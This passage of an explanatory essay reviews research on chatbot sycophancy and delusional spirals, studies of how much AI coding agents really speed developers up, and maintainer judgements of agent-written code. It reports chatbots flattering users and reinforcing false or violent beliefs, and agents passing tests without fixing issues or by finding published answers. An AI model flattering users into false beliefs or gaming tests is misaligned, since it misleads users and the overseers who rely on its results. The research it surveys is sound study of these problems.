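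*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 steps.

The honest data point moves her one step towards the falsehood with probability 2/5 and one step away with probability 3/5, for an average of 2/5 − 3/5 = −1/5 of a step. The two effects add up to

2*q* − 1 − 1/5 = 2*q* − 6/5 steps per round.

This is negative only while *q* is below 3/5, or 60%, so she moves towards the truth on average only below that point. A single net confirmation takes her from 50% to exactly 60%.

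After six net confirmations she is at 92%. The flattery now moves her an average of 0.84 steps towards the falsehood per round. An honest data point is as informative as it was at the start and still moves her 0.2 steps back, so she would now need five per round instead of one. These are averages, and any one conversation can go the other way by chance. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) also finds a critical threshold in a different mathematical model of the same problem. Beyond that threshold, sycophantic feedback strengthens the user's initial view.

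A strong external check can still correct a false belief after it has become entrenched. If a user is 99.2% sure of the falsehood, at odds of 130 to 1, and gets a test result that is 100 times more likely if she is wrong, her odds drop to 1.3 to 1, or 56%, which is back below the threshold. Asking a colleague to skim the work is more like adding one weak data point. The list of unused files that ended the plugin project was closer to the 100-to-1 test.

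### Experiments with people

Real people are not ideal reasoners, but *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) came close to testing a naive user with a factual bot. In the experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it, and between rounds a chatbot showed them another sequence.

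Among participants who got sequences chosen to fit their guess about the rule, such as 8-10-12, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got random even numbers. The lowest rate, 5.9%, was among people using an ordinary chatbot with no instructions about which sequences to choose. That chatbot also raised confidence about as much as chatbots that the researchers had told to be sycophantic. The sequences chosen to fit people's guesses all obeyed the rule, so they misled people without giving them any false information.

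Random sequences seem to have helped participants more than sequences chosen to contradict their guesses. Only 14.1% found the rule when the chatbot chose contradictory sequences, about half the rate for random ones. Participants whose chatbot was told to praise them did no worse than those using the ordinary chatbot, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the tone. The experiment had no group working without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using the ordinary chatbot was worse than using none.

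Bo and colleagues had 24 students who were new to machine learning debug two prediction programs, each with four planted errors. Every student worked on one program with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful advice, and ended up with worse programs. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

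The students could run their program at any time and see how accurately it predicted data it had not been trained on. This gave them an external check, but they could not tell from a low score which of their ideas was wrong, so they had to ask the chatbot. The study was small, and the researchers had built the agreeable chatbot to endorse mistakes, so ordinary chatbots probably do less damage. Still, the study shows that novices may not notice sycophancy even when they can compare two chatbots directly.

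*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the spiral. About 1,500 people made decisions in ten of 30 tasks, such as forecasting a company's earnings or sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to the decision. The AI was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised favouring the person's initial leaning. Even so, chatting with it moved people who leaned opposite ways closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas agreement that strengthened their leanings would have moved them further apart. In tasks with a correct answer, chatting also made people more accurate.

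Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite. Instructing the AI to be more sycophantic weakened the effect but still did not drive people further apart than no chat at all. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than the rest did. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, much as the informed user does. They also compared 102 other models and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic.

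This is good evidence that a short, slanted conversation often does more good than harm, because even a sycophantic model's replies include things people had not considered. It is weaker evidence about long conversations, since the ones studied lasted about three minutes, with four or five AI replies. In Chandra and colleagues' model, five confirmations in a row would raise a naive user's confidence from 50% to 88%, well short of certainty. A few people could also go badly wrong without changing the average much.

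### Long conversations that went wrong

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) draws on 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. These theories are part of a wider pattern of supposed breakthroughs made with AI. The chatbots often treated a user's idea as momentous. One told a user that a design change was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

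The study's percentages should be read with caution. Moore and colleagues put the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic at more than 80% in their introduction but more than 70% in their results. They also give two figures, 33% and 17%, for how often chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts. Their count of sycophantic messages includes those that only restate what the user said, which is not necessarily flattery.

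An AI labelled the messages, and human raters checked a sample. The AI labelled 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as ascribing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, but a majority of the raters agreed with only 4 of the 13 such labels they checked. It labelled 65% as containing ordinary praise and encouragement, and a majority agreed with 15 of the 18 they checked, so that figure is more trustworthy. It still can't serve as an estimate of π, because some of the encouragement may have been deserved.

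The logs also come only from people who were harmed, so they can't show how often spirals happen, or whether other users get less praise. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a companion study of the same logs, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined who influenced whom, using a model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The model predicted users' messages much better when it included the chatbot's influence on them, so the chatbots were probably not just echoing delusions that would have developed anyway. But this is a statistical pattern, and something outside the conversation could have affected both sides.

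Users influenced the chatbots strongly but briefly, while the chatbots influenced users less strongly but for longer. The largest cumulative influence was from the chatbots' own earlier messages on their later ones. Chandra and colleagues' bot has no memory of its own earlier messages and responds only to the user's latest opinion. If the pattern is causal, a user with doubts would do better to ask in a new conversation than at the end of a long one.

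Allan Brooks came to believe, after long conversations with a chatbot, that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues cite press reports, based on his transcripts, that he eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral into false belief. Eugene Torres, an accountant who became convinced that he was trapped in a false universe, also suspected sycophancy and continued to spiral.

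Their cases support the claim that suspicion is not enough, but they don't fit the informed user very well. When she concludes that the bot is sycophantic, she follows Bayes' rule and discounts everything it has told her, including the replies that first convinced her. A person who becomes suspicious after twelve confirmations may discount only the replies that follow, and ignoring all of those would still leave him 99% confident. The transcripts, as Chandra and colleagues describe them, don't show that Brooks reasoned this way, but it is one way a suspicious user could stay convinced.

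### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows what value of π is realistic. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70%, based on a test called SycEval, in which a user disputes a model's answers. Pulipaka and colleagues object that SycEval counts every change of answer as sycophancy, including justified ones. Batista and Griffiths report that models went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also points out that SycEval changes the timing and the strength of the user's objections together. In any case, how often a model backs down in an argument is different from how often it flatters in ordinary conversation.

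The result also depends on the starting belief of 50%. Few people would start out thinking it 50% likely that they had discovered new mathematics. Someone who starts at 1% needs 23 net confirmations to reach 99%, and would voice the idea so rarely at first that a flattering bot would mostly confirm the sensible view. The model therefore explains how a suspicion that someone already takes seriously can grow, but not how they come to take an outlandish idea seriously. Real chatbots can supply the idea. In one of the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, a user asked for mind-blowing insights and the chatbot came up with a new framework for physics, which the two then developed together.

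A real reply can also seem to both support and challenge a claim. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a rater noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged a user's inaccurate claims but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate them. A user could read such a reply as contradiction or confirmation. People also have feelings about their ideas, and someone who has given up weeks of sleep for a project has reasons to read it as confirmation.

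The user in the model considers the same question for all 100 rounds, whereas someone building with an agent keeps asking for more features. Forty favourable reports about small features can make that person more confident that the whole product is worth having, although none of the reports was about that.

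## Are people who work with AI as productive as they feel?

Developers who build with an agent for a month form an opinion about how fast the work is going, but that opinion is hard to check because they rarely build the same feature both with and without the agent. They know that a task took an afternoon but can only guess how long it would have taken by hand. The perception gap is the difference between how much people think AI speeds them up and how much it measurably does, so measuring it requires both people's estimates of the speedup and the actual effect for those same people.

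### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that measured developers' actual and perceived productivity. METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran the trial between February and June 2025 and paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they knew well. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

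Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

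The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so using AI to write longer code or split one job into several pull requests could not make them look more productive. Many earlier studies lacked this safeguard. According to Becker and colleagues, studies of real work that counted lines of code, commits or pull requests reported increases of 14% to 51%. A 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues found a 56% speed-up from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but the programmers were writing a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass.

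The trial's measure is the percentage change in time due to AI:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

If AI halves the time, *S* is −50%. The developers recorded their own working time on each task, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for. By chance, the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder, judging by the forecasts, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Without that adjustment, the slowdown would have been 34% instead of 19%.

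The table applies the percentages to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (confidence interval 102 to 139) |

Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%, a gap of 39 percentage points.

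The gap is better established than the slowdown. At the favourable end of the interval, AI added only 2% to the time, which is practically no effect, but the developers would still have been wrong by 22 percentage points. They were fairly good at judging how long tasks would take, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. They could check each forecast when they finished the task, but they never found out how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

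### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and it slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. It also lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-time contributors have, such as which old behaviour must not be broken.

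Over-optimism is the remaining explanation. Developers could have worked without AI on any task, so if they had known when it was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it and lost little time. A few said that using AI took less effort, so some may have accepted a delay in exchange for easier work, but Becker and colleagues could not tell whether this mattered. The trial was too small to measure each explanation separately.

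Screen recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They instead spent that time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more often.

Few of these conditions apply to a person starting a new program alone, and Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects. The 19% slowdown applies to experienced people using early 2025 tools on code they knew very well. Those models are long out of date, so the figure doesn't show how fast anyone works with an agent today.

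### The second trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were spreading among open-source developers. The results, published in February (METR, 2026), cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

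METR called its own data unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

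Withholding a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two tasks like the ones this participant avoided. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no time saved.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another and did not know how to divide their hours between the two. METR considered these problems less severe. It concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound for these developers, and that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

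An outside analysis suggests how much the missing tasks might matter. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) calculated a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample. It was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% for the rest, so developers may have been partly able to predict where AI helps. However, TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a bigger difference. TFD then estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that they resembled the most favourable cases in the data. This estimate is rough and deliberately high, but it would still be too low if the missing tasks included many like the 20-hour ones, because nothing in the observed data resembles them.

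### A dashboard nobody needed

Even an accurate answer about speed can mislead about productivity, because people with an agent do different work. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how the value question was worded.

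One of METR's examples is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard that the project doesn't much need. Suppose the researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 4 of them on the dashboard, which would have taken 120 hours by hand. The other 36 hours go to the usual work, which AI doesn't affect. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the researcher can truthfully report working 156 ÷ 40 = 3.9 times as fast. But if nobody uses the dashboard, the week produced only 36 hours' worth of useful work, or 0.9 times the usual amount. To break even, the dashboard has to be worth 4 hours of the usual work, regardless of how much time AI saved in building it.

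METR staff call this a "Cadillac task", meaning one that a person does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the hours saved suggest. Shore (2026), an engineer, also separates speed from value in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, defining productivity as value produced divided by money spent. A team can deliver faster while building the wrong thing. A measure of speed would have counted the unrequested recommendation engine in the consultant's Obsidian plugin as a gain.

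Most new tasks are not worthless, and measuring only the old ones would understate what AI does. METR (2026) showed this in a note published in May, which compares three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster a person could do the work they did before AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the work they do now would have taken without AI.
- Uplift in value is how much more valuable their output has become.

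Suppose an engineer splits an 8-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. Before AI, a document takes 1 hour and a pull request takes 5, so the engineer produces 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests per day. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to 1 hour but doesn't speed up documents, so the engineer now produces 4 of each.

The old work would now take 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.67 times. The new work would once have taken 4 + 20 = 24 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 3 times. To measure value, METR assumes the engineer needs both kinds of output and takes the square root of documents times pull requests. That gives √(4 × 4) = 4 now, compared with √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 before, an uplift of 2.24 times.

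This engineer could accurately answer 3 times for speed and about 2 times for value, which is close to the median answers in METR's survey. The difference between the two medians is therefore not in itself a perception gap. But METR's ordering, in which value lies between the other two measures, holds only for people who know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. Someone who misjudges how much AI helps, or which work to choose, can fall below all three figures, as the researcher with the dashboard did.

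### Checking the tenfold claims

METR looked more closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more of its value questions. Two had published work that METR could examine, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because they described agents doing more than METR thought agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

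None of the seven claims held up as a tenfold gain in value, but METR could check only two of them against public work, and some value isn't visible in public work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey, so the sample may be skewed toward people with unusually strong views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic or too cautious.

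Amy Deng of METR tried to measure time savings without relying on workers' own estimates. She collected 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff members in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same output, and Deng divided this by the time each person had spent with the agent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

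Deng treats these figures as a loose upper bound. They leave out the hours people spent without Claude Code, and much of the work was optional. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, about half were work the person would not have done without AI. The judge also counted a request as successful if the user moved on without complaining. In decoupled work, users often move on from things that don't work, so this method would count the abandoned tools from Ronacher's sleepless months as time saved.

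### How much reaches the user

Company records reduce the guesswork about what would have happened without AI, because researchers can compare firms that adopt a tool early with firms that adopt it later. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, made this comparison using about 300 million work events from some 700 firms up to March 2026. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished tasks, those whose code the firm had put into use, rose only slightly, and the rise could have been chance. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

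Larger tasks could have hidden a real gain, but Chen and Stratton found no sign that tasks had grown. They found a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. An engineer in such a firm may be right to feel faster, since agents can save the engineer time while the reviewer spends more. METR's trials would not have captured the extra review time, because they recorded only the developer's hours.

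These estimates cover everyone at a firm that adopted agents, including engineers who rarely used them, so they are low for regular users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found larger gains when they compared developers who use AI with those who don't. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, published in September 2026, coding activity rose by up to 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. App store releases also increased, but downloads and user reviews did not increase as much.

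A 30% rise in released software is a substantial gain. Of these measures, only downloads and reviews depend on users, and they can understate the software's value. People have limited time for new apps, so total downloads may barely rise even when the apps improve, and a program written for one small business can be worth a lot without appearing in an app store. Still, if users largely ignored the extra releases, those releases were probably less useful on average than the earlier ones.

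### Gains inside an AI company

The largest reported gains come from the companies that make the models. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

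Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the figure still implies a large gain. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, a researcher's total output more than doubles under standard economic models. Under METR's square-root formula, for example, eight times as many pull requests with the same number of documents gives √8, or about 2.8, times the value. Others at METR disagree with Kwa. The estimate depends mostly on the assumption about quality, which is doubtful for code written by agents. METR's *Notes* summarises a study in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed automated tests.

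METR then examined whether faster work at Anthropic was producing better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

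This is some of the best evidence that AI-assisted work can be much more productive, because it concerns what the researchers achieved, not how much code they wrote or how fast they felt. But AI research is a favourable case, because researchers can score a new model on a test, so a change that doesn't help is likely to show up quickly. Lorica notes that it is unclear how far the result applies to messier work.

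METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) also used a task with a score. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't withhold work or switch to easier work. Nobody had to give up AI, which avoided the refusals that spoiled the earlier trial. However, the 1.8 figure measures only the advantage of one model over another, and the advantage over working by hand could be far larger.

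### What remains of the perception gap

All the evidence for the size of the perception gap comes from 16 developers in early 2025. When METR published its survey in May 2026, it knew of no other study that had compared people's estimates with a measured effect for the same group and outcome. The second trial can't show the size of the gap because METR does not trust that trial's measured effect.

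Subtracting 40 points from every claim people make today would be a mistake. The gap may have shrunk, because a drop from 20 hours to 2 is much easier to notice than a drop from 120 minutes to 100. It may also have grown, because people now run several agents at once and take on work they would never have done by hand, so they have nothing familiar to compare it with. When METR asked staff to estimate their own time savings on a few days of Claude Code sessions, they gave lower figures than the AI judge did. The judge tended to overestimate, so the staff may not have underestimated their savings, but their answers show that people don't always give the highest number available.

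The survey contains one hint that people have not corrected their earlier impressions. In 2026, the median respondent recalled that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR notes that this is close to what the developers in its first trial believed at the time, when AI was slowing them down. Most respondents did different kinds of work from those developers, often on code they knew less well, so they may have remembered correctly.

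Strong feelings about AI tools do not show that the tools make people more productive, either. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep the tools for that month, but nobody had to pay. METR suggests repeating the question with real stakes, by taking the tools away from some respondents for a month. It is also wary of surveys that companies run on their own staff. METR (2026) gave little weight to one that Anthropic had cited in a risk report, partly because the sample was small and partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

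## Does AI-written code hold up when others judge it?

Automated tests are the quickest way to judge code, but even tests someone else wrote cover only the behaviour their author thought to test. A maintainer reviewing a change also considers whether it breaks something else, whether the next contributor will understand it, and whether the project needs it.

### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding ability, consists of 500 real issues (mostly bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source projects. An agent gets the issue and the project's code as it stood at the time, and writes a patch, a set of changes meant to resolve the issue. An automated grader then runs tests the agent has not seen. In March, METR (2026) published a study in which maintainers of some of these projects decided whether they would merge such patches.

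Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models. The grader had passed 265 of these and failed the other 31, which were included to check whether it had wrongly failed any. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had merged. Nobody told the maintainers where each patch came from.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had once been good enough to merge. On average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over minor fixes. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, for example, its corrected score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

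On average, the corrected scores were 24 percentage points lower than the automated grader's, and the uncorrected scores were 35 points lower. These gaps imply that the models passed the grader on roughly 58% of issues and that maintainers would have merged their patches for about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

The correction is based on only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty this adds. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would then be between about 16 and 30 points, so there is little doubt that it exists.

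Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor (too long, for instance, or at odds with the project's conventions). The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that had passed without properly fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of Anthropic's models.

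Grader scores also rose about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates. If that continued, the benchmark would become more misleading, but METR treats the trend as weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. The trend ran the other way in scikit-learn, one of the three projects.

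The comparison with people disadvantaged the agents because each had a single attempt and got no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after a first review. But METR also helped the agents by removing leftover debugging files from their patches and telling maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current agents.

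Tests can also reject good work. When OpenAI explained why it no longer uses SWE-bench Verified, it described an issue whose tests require a function named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of them.

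### A benchmark built on maintainers' standards

In June 2026 Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, published a benchmark that tries to grade patches as a maintainer would. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They listed criteria for a good patch on each task. Some are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. Others cover qualities such as readability.

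A patch scores zero if it fails any blocker, and otherwise earns a weighted share of the criteria it meets. If 6 patches out of 10 clear the blockers and those 6 earn 80% on average, the model scores 48%, so a score is usually lower than the share of patches a maintainer would accept.

The grading uses ordinary tests to check whether the patch works. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes without the fix can't detect the bug. Other rules limit which files the agent may touch and how much it may change. A language model judges the quality of the code against the maintainers' written criteria. This is a weaker check than a test, though the task authors tried to get bad solutions past the grading and fixed the weaknesses they found.

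Tests can miss structural flaws in code, as one task shows. The task was to write a helper function that prints all of a program's warnings to the error output with the prefix "warning:". When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and sent the others straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will get there. This is a small case of technical debt, a flaw in the structure of code that makes later changes slower or riskier, and the maintainer had made it a blocker.

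Opus 4.8 was the best model at launch, scoring 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Models have improved quickly since then. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on a revised version of the first benchmark. On the new benchmark, which has more blockers and requires larger changes, Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, while the other six models in the comparison scored below 30%.

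Models can score much higher on benchmarks that rely on tests. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, one such benchmark, and 29.3% on FrontierCode. The tasks differ, so some of that gap reflects harder problems rather than stricter judging. Agents also sometimes pass tests without solving the task, for instance by finding the published answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark gives zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet.

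Lu and colleagues did not report a human comparison for FrontierCode, which makes its scores hard to interpret. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches, so experienced contributors would probably not score 100% on FrontierCode either. Its standard may be higher than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its checks often found cases that the merged code did not handle.

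### Why real projects accept more

Real projects accept far more agent-written code than these studies suggest. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code. Projects merged 475 (83.8%) of them, compared with 91.0% of 567 human-written pull requests. Only 4.4% of the rejections were for technical faults in the approach or the code. More common reasons were that the project had moved on or the change was too complex.

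| | What gets judged | Chance to revise | Who judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Patches that passed the tests | No | Maintainers, for a study | About half accepted, after correction |
| Cognition, FrontierCode 2.0 | Every attempt | No | Tests, rules and a language model | Best score 45.5% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Pull requests that a developer chose to submit | Yes | The project itself | 83.8% merged |

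In Watanabe and colleagues' data, unlike in the other two studies, developers could screen Claude Code's patches before submitting them. They could discard a poor patch or ask for another, and the project would never see it. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), the human-written pull requests used for comparison came from the same developers, so the projects already tended to accept their work.

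Revision matters at least as much. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), people revised nearly half of the merged Claude Code pull requests before merging. Since 83.8% of all the agent's pull requests were merged, somewhere between 40% and 50% were merged as the agent wrote them, which is close to the other results in the table. This share is not the agent's success rate, because people revise human-written pull requests too, and some of the revisions may have been trivial.

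Merging also does not always involve an independent judgement. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examines 11,048 closed pull requests from several agents, about 11% of which had no human review. In a manually inspected sample, only 35.7% of the rejections were clear agent failures, and 33.1% had no visible explanation. Results also depended on where people used each agent. Projects often merged work from Codex and Cursor without discussion, while people more often used Copilot and Devin in projects with elaborate procedures.

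A high merge rate shows that a developer and an agent can together produce work that a project will accept. It is weaker evidence of what the agent can do alone, and little evidence of how well the code will hold up over time. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge was a poor guide to the quality of the code afterwards.

### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

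Researchers have to follow whole projects for months to find out how code ages. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) does this for 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each project's adoption by the first appearance of a configuration file in which projects can store instructions for Cursor.

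He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Projects speed up and slow down for many reasons, so only comparing each project before and after it adopted Cursor would be misleading. Suppose adopters go from 1,000 to 1,800 lines of new code per month, a factor of 1.8, while similar projects without Cursor go from 1,000 to 1,200, a factor of 1.2. The estimated effect of Cursor is then 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5, or a 50% increase.

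The actual analysis had to deal with projects that adopted Cursor in different months:

1. He and colleagues matched the adopters with 1,380 projects that never adopted Cursor but used the same main programming language and had a similar history of activity.
2. They fitted a statistical model to all the months in which a project was not using Cursor, including the adopters' months before adoption. The model allows for each project's usual level, for events that affect all projects in a given month, and for differences such as size and age.
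3. They used the model to predict what each adopter would have done without Cursor.
4. They compared the prediction with what actually happened and averaged the differences.

The method assumes that without Cursor, the adopters would have followed the same path as the other projects. Nobody can test that directly, but the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. The assumption could still fail if teams tended to adopt Cursor when they were starting a period of intense work, which would have produced a burst of code anyway.

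In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines as predicted. The gain was gone after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by an average of 29%, and the number of commits did not change significantly.

The effects on quality lasted. Each month, He and colleagues ran SonarQube, a program that inspects code without executing it, on every project. Warnings about possible bugs, security problems and hard-to-maintain code rose by 30%, and complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%. Duplicated code did not increase significantly.

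The 30% and 42% increases are in totals for the whole project, which rise as the project grows, so they don't show how much worse each line was. In a second analysis that accounted for growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and complexity was about 9% higher than in comparable projects without Cursor. Most of the extra debt therefore came from writing more code quickly, which would also have created debt if people had written it by hand. The 9% increase is better evidence that the code itself was more complicated.

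### Did the debt slow the projects down?

He et al. also tested whether a project's complexity in one month affected how much code it added in the next. In their model, doubling complexity cuts the lines added by about 39%, and doubling the number of warnings cuts them by about 33%. (The paper gives 64.5% for complexity, but that is how much the lines added would rise if complexity halved. The coefficient is −0.718, and 2^−0.718 is about 0.61.)

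By the same arithmetic, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by roughly 22%. That drop matters, but it is too small to explain why the early gains disappeared. In this model, using Cursor multiplies the lines added by about 2.8, and complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel that out. He and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suggest that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, and so were probably still using it, the projects continued to add more code than predicted.

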